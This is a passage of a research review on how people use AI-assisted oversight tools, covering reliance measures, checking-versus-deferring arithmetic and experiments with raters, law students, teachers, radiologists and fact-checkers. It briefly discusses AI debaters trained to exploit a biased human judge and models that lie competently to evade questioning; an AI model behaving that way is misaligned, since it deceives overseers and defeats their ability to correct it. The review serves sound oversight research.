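# How people use AI-assisted oversight tools, and whether training brings their use closer to what designers intended

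## Oversight tools, their intended use and how departures are measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by a person, who usually has the authority to correct its answers, reverse its decisions or stop its actions. Companies that train AI models depend on it because people's ratings of a model's answers help shape how the model behaves later. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. As AI systems take on harder work, checking them gets harder, so people increasingly have software to help. An *oversight tool* is software that helps a person evaluate or monitor an AI system's outputs or actions, often by using AI itself. The *overseer* is the person who does the checking, such as a paid rater, teacher, clinician, software developer or auditor.

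*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at Google DeepMind to help raters decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer is true. The assistant splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web and picks out quotations relevant to each claim. It can also write its reasoning and give a verdict, but in one version the rater sees only the search results and a numbered list of quotations with links. On-screen notes warned raters that some claims might be missing and that a quotation, though certain to come from the linked page, might be irrelevant, insufficient or untrustworthy.

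The warnings imply an *intended strategy*, the way a tool's designers assume or instruct people to use it. The rater should read each quotation, judge whether the source is reliable and whether it settles the claim, notice claims that have no evidence beside them, search further if necessary, and then decide. She could instead tick "accurate" because the list is long and full of links, or skip the list and go with what she already believed. Either would be a *departure from intended use*, a difference between the intended strategy and what overseers do, even if her answer was right.

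Evidence on this question comes from studies of several kinds of work. Raters judge AI answers, sometimes with the help of a critique or of two opposing arguments. Teachers and clinicians review grades or diagnoses that an AI has proposed. Data scientists read explanations of a model's predictions, such as a display of the words that most influenced a prediction. Developers approve or refuse the actions of a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands largely on its own. The checks differ a lot between these jobs (opening a link, looking at the patient again, reading a command before it runs), but in each job a person can either test an AI output or accept it without testing. Experiments in which people receive AI advice on their own decisions also count for this reason, although the participants are not assigned to supervise the AI.

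### Why the overseer's reasoning matters

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI safety depends on facts about people as well as machines. One way to get an AI system to do what people want is to ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better, and train the system on their replies. Some replies will be wrong because people have biases, lack expert knowledge and can follow only a limited amount of reasoning in the time they have. Irving and Askell therefore turned to methods that help people judge better, using *debate* as their example. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the debaters only for winning, so the method yields true answers only if the truth is the most convincing thing to tell that judge.

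A good judge can follow an argument she could never have produced herself, and can check it for consistency and against facts within her reach. If she can check facts but does not know where to look, an honest debater can show her. A judge with a strong *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes, will accept misleading evidence that suits her and resist the argument that exposes it. Training would then produce debaters that exploit her. Irving and Askell concluded that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. They guessed, by their own account from intuition, that the method works above some threshold of judging ability and makes things worse below it. The range of ability between these two outcomes might be very wide, and the threshold might vary from question to question.

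An anecdote in the same paper shows how a judge can go wrong without being stupid or biased. In an informal debate about a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and named the lying debater as the honest one. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. For a second debate, on a different question, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt with questions, and every judge who saw the transcript identified the liar. They do not offer this as data, and one debate in each format proves little. But the first judge followed the procedure and still failed, and the remedy was to change the format.

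Irving and Askell left open whether training can make people better judges, but they drew hope from research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and a brief course in probability made forecasters in general more accurate for a year or two. Irving and Askell wanted to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They also pointed out that the designer of an oversight scheme, unlike most psychologists, can train the judges, drop those who do badly, and rephrase or omit questions.

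The forecasting analogy is imperfect because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Overseers matter most on questions where nobody has the answer, so neither the judge nor her trainer gets that feedback. Experiments therefore have to use questions with known answers, and someone must then show that the skill carries over to other subjects. Irving and Askell listed this transfer as an open question.

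### Four conditions for effective oversight

Good reasoning is not enough if the overseer has nothing to reason with, or no power to act on the result. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

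- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which intervention would help.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
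- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may have the other three and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as requirements for moral responsibility too, so on their account an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and intends to do the job.

Of these conditions, the rater's evidence list helps with epistemic access and little else. It doesn't remove her reason to hurry if her employer pays by the item, or give her causal power if nobody uses her rating. A tool can therefore work as designed while the oversight around it fails. The framework helps sort the possible causes when overseers depart from the intended strategy, but it doesn't predict how often oversight fails this way. It rests on conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately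 leave words like "sufficient" vague because what counts as sufficient differs between a factory robot and an admissions tool.

The conditions also seem to affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how people felt, and those without a choice may have known just as much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on co-design workshops to apply the four conditions to interfaces. It proposes that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, though design may not stop someone with conflicting interests.

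Sterz and colleagues discuss several obstacles, including *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary information. They use a definition from earlier research, in which people treat the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias is most likely when a system works well, because paying attention to something else is then rational. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness.

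Automation bias inclines an overseer towards the AI's answer and confirmation bias towards her own opinion, so the two conflict when she and the AI disagree. When they agree, both biases incline her to accept the answer with little scrutiny. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. An observer who knows only that an overseer accepted an answer she already believed can't tell which bias influenced her, or whether either did.

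Training is unusual among the helpful factors Sterz and colleagues list because it "could in principle" serve all four conditions. It could teach people to recognise errors, notice when their attention slips, use the controls they have and understand what the job asks of them. But they note that earlier studies of such measures gave inconsistent results. Well-meant rules can also backfire, since an overseer who must file a report every time she overrules the system may stop overruling it.

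### Behaviour, self-report and accuracy

Researchers can check whether overseers follow an intended strategy by examining what they did, asking them what they did, or scoring their answers. These methods measure different things, but studies often use one as a proxy for another.

Logs and screen recordings give the most direct evidence of a rater's strategy. They show whether she opened the links, how long she stayed on each page and whether she ran her own search. They don't show whether she understood what she read, or even whether she was reading while a page was open. Interviews and questionnaires can reveal reasons that logs don't contain, for instance that a clinician ignored a warning because the last ten were false alarms. But people don't always report their own behaviour accurately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers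 on a scale of trust and belief correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425, about 18% of the variance), and more weakly with how often they used the AI's explanations in their decisions (r = 0.26, about 7%). Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance on the system.

Questions about trust measure use even less directly, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust her bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is her best option. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected subjective measures. They concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people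 rely on AI appropriately.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to collect and the easiest to read too much into. In an invented example, two raters each review 100 answers from an AI that is right on 80 of them. The first accepts everything and scores 80. The second checks every answer carefully, catches 12 of the 20 errors, and wrongly overrules 12 of the 80 correct answers. She also scores 80, although she followed the intended strategy throughout and the first rater never did. Raees and Papangelis make the related point that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it.

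A rise in the score can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of cases in which participants relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The paper cautions against reading this gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

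### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues devised a finer measure, which asks for one extra piece of information: what the person would have answered alone. The participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and the person would otherwise have been right. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring the AI's output when it is right and would have corrected the person. From these cases come two ratios:

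- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person stays correct.
- Relative AI-reliance (RAIR): of the cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice, the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.

Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect overseer would score 1 on each. The table gives a worked example with invented counts for one overseer who answers 100 two-option questions.

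| First answer | AI advice | Cases | What the overseer does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps it in 9, switches in 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 10, keeps it in 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her RSR is 9/15, or 0.60, with six cases of over-reliance. Her RAIR is 10/25, or 0.40, with fifteen cases of under-reliance. When she and the AI disagreed, she kept her first answer 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so she has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. Her score rose from 65 right answers to 69 only because the AI, which was right on 75 questions, is better at this task than she is. Switching her answer on a random 40% of the disagreements would have worked equally well on average.

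The two ratios have to be read together, because someone who never changes her mind has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always adopts the AI's answer has the reverse. A person is distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice only when the two ratios add up to more than 1.

This matters for Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that saw plain advice, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR 29.59%, meaning that participants kept a correct first answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. That looks much more like general stubbornness than a strong ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR. In the group that also saw highlighted words as an explanation, RAIR was higher, at 38.87% (p = 0.05, only just significant), while RSR was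 little different, at 69.45%. This group kept right answers about eight percentage points more often than wrong ones, which shows some discrimination, though not much.

An intervention can also raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The confidence intervals were very wide (0.3 to 32.9% higher, 1.0 to 24.6% lower), so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. If only one ratio had been reported, the same explanations would have looked like a success or a failure depending on which ratio it was.

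The method excludes cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. In the invented example, this removes 60 of the 100 cases. The exclusion is sensible, but if agreement does reduce scrutiny, it removes the cases that people check least.

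Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. Sterz and colleagues list it among the ways to protect independent thinking, since people who have already decided are less likely to anchor on the AI's output. Most real tools show that output straight away. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the two-step procedure and 20 used novices, so reliance figures typically come from novices who had to answer before seeing any advice. The first answer may also become less independent over time. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use an AI to help tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, and noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the estimates people gave before seeing its next piece of advice.

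Some studies measure over-reliance without collecting a first answer from each rater. Jain and colleagues took the cases in which their assistant's verdict was wrong and compared raters who had its help with a separate group who did not. They counted the extra errors in the assisted group as over-reliance. This method avoids interfering with how raters work, but it gives only a group average. Another problem, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge, is that the assistant can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence, and a rater who uses that evidence well has relied on the tool appropriately. Other authors count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Because definitions differ, rates of over-reliance from different papers are often not comparable.

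### When checking beats deferring

All this assumes that an overseer who checks the AI's output will do better than one who accepts whatever it produces, but she may not. Simple arithmetic, which doesn't come from any of the papers named above, shows when she will.

Take questions with two possible answers, and let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The overseer overrules a share *h* of the AI's wrong answers (helpful overruling) and a share *f* of its right ones (false alarms). With only two options, overruling a wrong answer always produces a right one and overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. Her final accuracy is then

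a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Plain deference gives an accuracy of a. Checking beats it when (1 − a)h is greater than af, in other words when the errors she repairs outnumber the correct answers she spoils. Rearranged, the condition is

h/f > a/(1 − a)

An overseer improves on accepting every answer only if the share of errors she catches (h) is large enough relative to the share of correct answers she overrules (f). With an AI that is right 75% of the time, h must be more than three times f. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times f. Suppose that a = 0.75 and that an overseer catches 40% of the errors but overrules 15% of the correct answers. Her accuracy is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.7375, or 73.75%, slightly below the 75% she would have reached by accepting every answer. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, even an overseer who caught every error would be less accurate than one who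 accepted every answer if she overruled more than about 5.3% of the correct answers.

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong advice at a rate of 0.40 when they had no explanations, so setting h to 0.40 is not pessimistic. At that rate, an overseer can overrule at most 13% of correct answers without reducing accuracy below the AI's own when the AI is right three times in four, and about 2% when it is right nineteen times in twenty. The limit is lower for questions with more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis of dengue can still replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

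By the same arithmetic, a laboratory experiment with many AI errors makes checking look more useful than it would be at work. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment could classify 86% of reviews correctly, but they chose sixteen test reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. With a at 0.5, checking improves accuracy whenever h exceeds f. A rough estimate from their published averages, assuming that first answers were equally good whether the AI was right or wrong, puts h near 0.40 and f near 0.31 for the group without explanations. At those rates, people would do better than an AI that is right half the time, but with one that is right 86% of the time, their accuracy would be only about 65%. People might well behave differently with a better AI, though.

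The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but in much oversight some are worse than others. A developer who lets a coding agent delete the wrong database loses far more than one who blocks a harmless command and has to run it herself. When a missed error does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the required ratio of h to f falls to a/(k(1 − a)). With a 95% accurate AI and k = 19, checking is worthwhile if the developer is more likely to overrule a wrong output than a right one.

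Deference also fails to provide an independent check, which is the purpose of oversight. An overseer who accepts every answer is only as accurate as the AI, and her approvals don't show whether any given answer is right. If the AI's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, her record of approvals would look the same. A company that used her ratings to train its next model would be training it on the current model's mistakes.

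The overseer who scored 73.75% did slightly worse than the 75% accuracy of the answers she reviewed, but her objections still help locate errors. She overrules about 21 of every 100 answers, and about 10 of those are wrong. The error rate is therefore 47% among the answers she disputes, compared with 25% overall, so a second reviewer could check the disputed answers first.

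## Experiments on whether evaluators check the AI or defer to it

A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues suggested that ordinary people could oversee a language model by talking to it. Participants who answered difficult questions while talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions about facts, and others from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. Bowman and colleagues thought the participants' questioning had helped them catch some of the model's mistakes. For example, participants asked the model for particular facts before asking for its answer, asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and asked for its reasoning in detail.

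In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on the MMLU questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The same was true in a replication. This pattern fits the account above poorly. Recchia and colleagues suggested that many participants had followed a simpler rule, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise taking the model's answer.

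That rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any checking of the model's answers. In an invented example, a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including seven that the model gets wrong. If she answers those 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she scores 82. Her gain over the model comes entirely from those seven questions, so it shrinks as models improve. Her score also doesn't show that she can spot errors on questions she couldn't have answered herself, which oversight of a stronger AI depends on.

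The correlation may instead arise because hard questions produce both long conversations and wrong answers. People ask again when they doubt the model's reply, and the replies they doubt tend to be about hard questions. Long conversations would then be associated with low accuracy even if every extra question helped a little. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare long and short conversations about equally hard questions, or randomly assign how long people may talk. Recchia and colleagues also concede that their explanation doesn't cover QuALITY, where people with the model beat the model as well.

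### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 according to the study's method section, although the introduction refers to GPT-4. It had correctly answered three of each participant's four questions when the researchers put them to it directly.

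All participants first received written guidelines that recommended the questioning practices Bowman and colleagues had highlighted. For each question, they gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. Half then read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. Everyone could then question the model freely, restart the conversation or regenerate a reply, and finally revise their answer and probability. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

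Conversation with the model raised people's accuracy from 55% on their first answers, barely better than guessing, to 71% on their final answers (95% confidence interval 68 to 74%). The model alone scored significantly higher, at 75%, so someone who pressed the button that sent it the original question and copied the reply could have expected to do better than the average participant.

By a rough count from the published figures, the model's direct answer was wrong for 192 of the 768 answers.

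| Model's direct answer | Answers | Participant right at the end | Participant wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 | about 103 |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 | 120 |

Participants ended up right on 37.5% of the questions that the model got wrong, and failed on about 18% of those it got right. The first rate is about twice the second, but by the break-even condition derived earlier, it had to be more than three times as high for participants to do better than copying the model. They could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, since their probabilities moved further towards its direct answer when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 82% confidence in a correct answer, and from 50% to 69% in a wrong one.

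Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations and found that 40 involved questioning of the intended kind. In these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. That is 21% of the 192 cases in which the model had started out wrong. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer this time, without obviously contradicting itself later, so deferring to it was enough. Of the remaining 12 participants, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer and one broke the rules by consulting an outside source. Recchia and colleagues did not do the same analysis for conversations that ended in a wrong answer, although a model whose answers change from one conversation to the next could also have led people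 to abandon correct answers.

Every participant received the guidelines, so the study can't show whether such guidelines improve questioning. It does show that people who have them can still do worse than the model. Telling half the participants about a £6 bonus had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the bonus was unusual. Participants would earn it if an AI that imitated their questioning style improved by ten percentage points on other questions, and nobody did. Numeracy predicted accuracy weakly (r = 0.25, or about 6% of the variance), which gives little support for using a short arithmetic test to pick good judges.

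Reading arguments for both answers did not measurably raise overall accuracy. The group that saw them scored 73% and the group that didn't scored 69%, but the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. However, people who saw both arguments moved less towards the model's direct answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones, though Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. People who saw both arguments were also less well calibrated. Their probabilities were further from the truth on average, because the other group trusted the model more and the model was right on three questions out of four.

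It is unclear how much of this applies to better models. GPT-3.5 readily contradicted itself, and many of the 40 rescues depended on the questioner noticing. A questioner would have far fewer contradictions to catch in a model that holds consistent but false beliefs, or in one that lies competently. The participant whose style worked best when an AI imitated it had unusually long conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that these mostly prompted the model to think again, which is different from finding a flaw in its claims.

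### Researching an answer the AI has already given

The second study removed the first study's seven-minute limit and let participants look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, an online marketplace, after each had satisfactorily completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The study used *open consultancy*, in which an AI picks the answer it prefers and argues for it to a human judge. The AI was GPT-4, and its answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

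For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of web research, which they recorded on video. They were not allowed to use other generative AI. Half also received six research questions, each marked with a priority, that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one Lojban example, the AI claimed that a sentence about crying at a funeral needed the word *klaku* rather than *krixa*. The high-priority research questions were, sensibly, what each of the two words means.

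The research questions made no difference to the overall score. People got 73% of answers right with them and 74% without (p = 0.19). In the first of two waves of participants, the group that had them did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. That gap disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to use the full 20 minutes, but this wave had only 39 people. An exploratory analysis found that both groups moved equally towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, but the group with research questions moved towards it less when it was right. The questions had therefore made people less confident in good answers without helping them recognise bad ones.

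Recchia and colleagues offer several explanations. Pursuing somebody else's list may have split people's attention, and some participants may have worked through it mechanically. The topics may also have been too specialised to learn in 20 minutes, and few people in the second wave took longer although the instructions allowed it. The best-supported explanation is that the list was poor. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to guide a non-expert productively, and only half of the questions marked as high priority. For the answers the AI had got wrong, they thought that at least one of the six questions would probably help, but often that fewer than half would. An overseer could use such a tool exactly as intended and still spend most of her time on dead ends, so the result is weak evidence about what better research questions might do.

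In both groups, people tended to become more confident in the AI's answers after 20 minutes of research, even when the answers were wrong, and even when participants stood to earn money for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants may have grown more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. But they infer this from the probabilities participants gave, which could have arisen without much bias. A wrong answer often contains several true statements and one false one, and an honest checker who verifies the true ones but never reaches the false one will also become more confident. The AI may also have erred specifically on questions where web pages mislead everyone. Having a large group research the same questions without knowing the AI's answer, and report probabilities in the same way, would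 help show whether bias was the cause.

Recchia and colleagues recruited a small group that worked without any AI, but it had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. With so few people, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 82%, so the similar averages don't show that the AI was useless. The spread of scores is more informative. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was twelve percentage points in the group without AI, but four among people who saw the AI's answers without research questions. Those people's scores clustered around 75%, the score they would have got by copying the AI every time. Seeing the answer first probably raised the scores of some weak researchers and lowered those of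 a few strong ones.

### Law students checking court files

In a trial on debt-collection cases in Los Angeles, people with AI help did better than people without it, and at least as well as the AI alone. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment to the company that is suing, but staff must first check that the papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

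Their assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, finds the relevant pages in the case file and extracts quotations or tables that relate to a requirement. Ordinary software then searches the original document for each extract and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining extracts. The user can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

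Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them all the same 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. The trial compares students with and without the AI assistant, so it cannot show the effect of training. Each student reviewed twelve cases against seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant made the right decision on a requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, which a reviewer may have to search many pages to find.

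Across the seven requirements, the published figures average roughly 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The one-point difference between the last two could be due to chance, though students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so to end up level with it or slightly ahead, they can have overruled only about 3 or 4% of its correct recommendations. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, the corresponding figure was about 18%.

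The obvious explanation for the difference is that the law students could check the assistant's claims quickly. If the assistant claimed that a debtor last paid on 4 December 2022, a student could check the sentence in the complaint. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. But the study didn't establish that quick checking made the difference, because it didn't test a version of the assistant without citations, and its website recorded decisions, time and confidence but not whether students opened the cited pages. The law students also had the advantage of knowing what the requirements meant, whereas Recchia and colleagues had chosen subjects their participants didn't know.

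The gains were also uneven in catching defects, where they matter most. Few cases were defective, so the catch rates are based on small numbers. With the assistant, students caught 94% of cases in which the company had asked for too much money, up from 61%, a difference of six cases out of 18. On the debtor's address, the catch rate fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case. Some over-reliance appeared across the requirements, though it affected few cases. The session lasted four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance or under-reliance could develop over weeks and months of use. They are planning a year-long study at the court.

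### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Court files vary, and so do the assistant's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed this variation by showing people the same mistake and changing only its supposed author. They sent 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The suggested grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the work deserved a 2. A list beside the work marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting. Each teacher then entered a grade.

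Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the average distance was 1.4 points if the suggestion carried a colleague's name and 1.6 points if it was labeled as AI. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background increases the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label (the raw averages differ by 14%). When the suggested grade was too lenient, the average distance was 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference well within chance. However, that comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

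The label had a small effect compared with the error that both groups left in place. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points out. The average teacher left nearly half of that error in place when a harsh grade carried a colleague's label, and nearly two-thirds when the grade was lenient, although teachers could work out the fair grade by counting correct answers. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the grade they were shown. Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. Some teachers wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or a child's family circumstances into account, and a teacher who gives marks for effort will not give a 2 just because one answer in five is correct. But such teachers should be equally common under either label, so they don't explain why the AI label mattered for harsh grades.

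It is less clear why it mattered. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers how able, fair and responsible they thought the grader was, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect. They interpret this as teachers taking severity as a sign of competence. The evidence is shaky. Teachers answered these questions after grading, so their answers may partly justify what they had just done. The paper also describes the AI label as raising perceived ability in the harsh case, yet reports that teachers rated the AI less able than a human colleague in both cases, with a smaller gap in the harsh one.

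The effect appeared among teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who described themselves as good with technology, but not measurably among their counterparts. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a public summary of the research, presents younger and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper, however, notes that some of the confidence intervals overlap and that readers should treat the differences between groups with caution. Still, its results give some reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes a person a better overseer.

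### Radiologists and fact-checkers who gave AI too little weight

Radiologists in a large experiment followed a good AI too little, the opposite of what automation bias would suggest. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, using an interface similar to the one they use at work. Depending on the condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists.

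The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them. The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, because the probabilities they gave moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure of themselves and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

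Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The first is giving the AI's prediction too little weight, which they call automation neglect. By their analysis, this error alone could waste some of the AI's benefit but never make diagnoses worse than having no AI at all. The harm comes from the second error, which is treating the AI's prediction and one's own reading as independent evidence when both are based on the same image. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises them to three to one. The radiologist and the AI both base their estimates on that shadow, and both arrive at three to one. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the combined odds would be nine to one, a probability of 90%. But both rely on the same shadow, so the probability is still 75%. A radiologist who makes this mistake can end up with a worse judgment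 than she had before seeing the AI's prediction, even if she generally gives the AI too little weight.

In the same line of research, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment with untrained online participants rather than professional fact-checkers. Participants classified statements as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

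If a calibrated AI gives probability *x* that a statement is true, anyone who follows it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger (95% at *x* = 0.95). When the AI was confident, participants' accuracy was significantly lower than this, so they must have been overruling it too often. In the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers on both projects, says he finds this puzzling, since people could have saved themselves effort by following a confident AI. They did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on their accuracy.

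People can overrule a good AI because they distrust it or because they overrate their own judgement, and the decision alone doesn't show which. Suppose a statement seems as likely to be true as false before anyone weighs the evidence. The AI puts the probability that it is true at 95%, or odds of nineteen to one. The participant has a hunch that it is false, worth perhaps two to one. If the hunch and the estimate rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are still nine and a half to one that the statement is true. She will call it false if she treats the AI's estimate as hardly better than a coin toss, or if she accepts the estimate but treats her hunch as worth thirty to one. To tell these two errors apart, Agarwal and colleagues compared judgements made with and without the AI's estimate, assuming that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. They found that the fact-checkers responded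 to the AI about as strongly as they should have but were far too confident in their own judgement.

Radiologists showed almost the opposite pattern from the fact-checkers. Moehring told Krass that radiologists have learned from long practice how much their own readings are worth, but neglect the AI. This is a plausible guess, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The explanation still matters for training, because a course on the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists but would do little for the fact-checkers, who needed to learn how often their own hunches are wrong.

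Even perfect use of the AI would not have prevented most of the fact-checkers' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of them to errors in combining evidence. The true share could be higher, but the estimate suggests that many of the other mistakes happened because neither the person nor the AI had good enough information.

### When people defer too much and when too little

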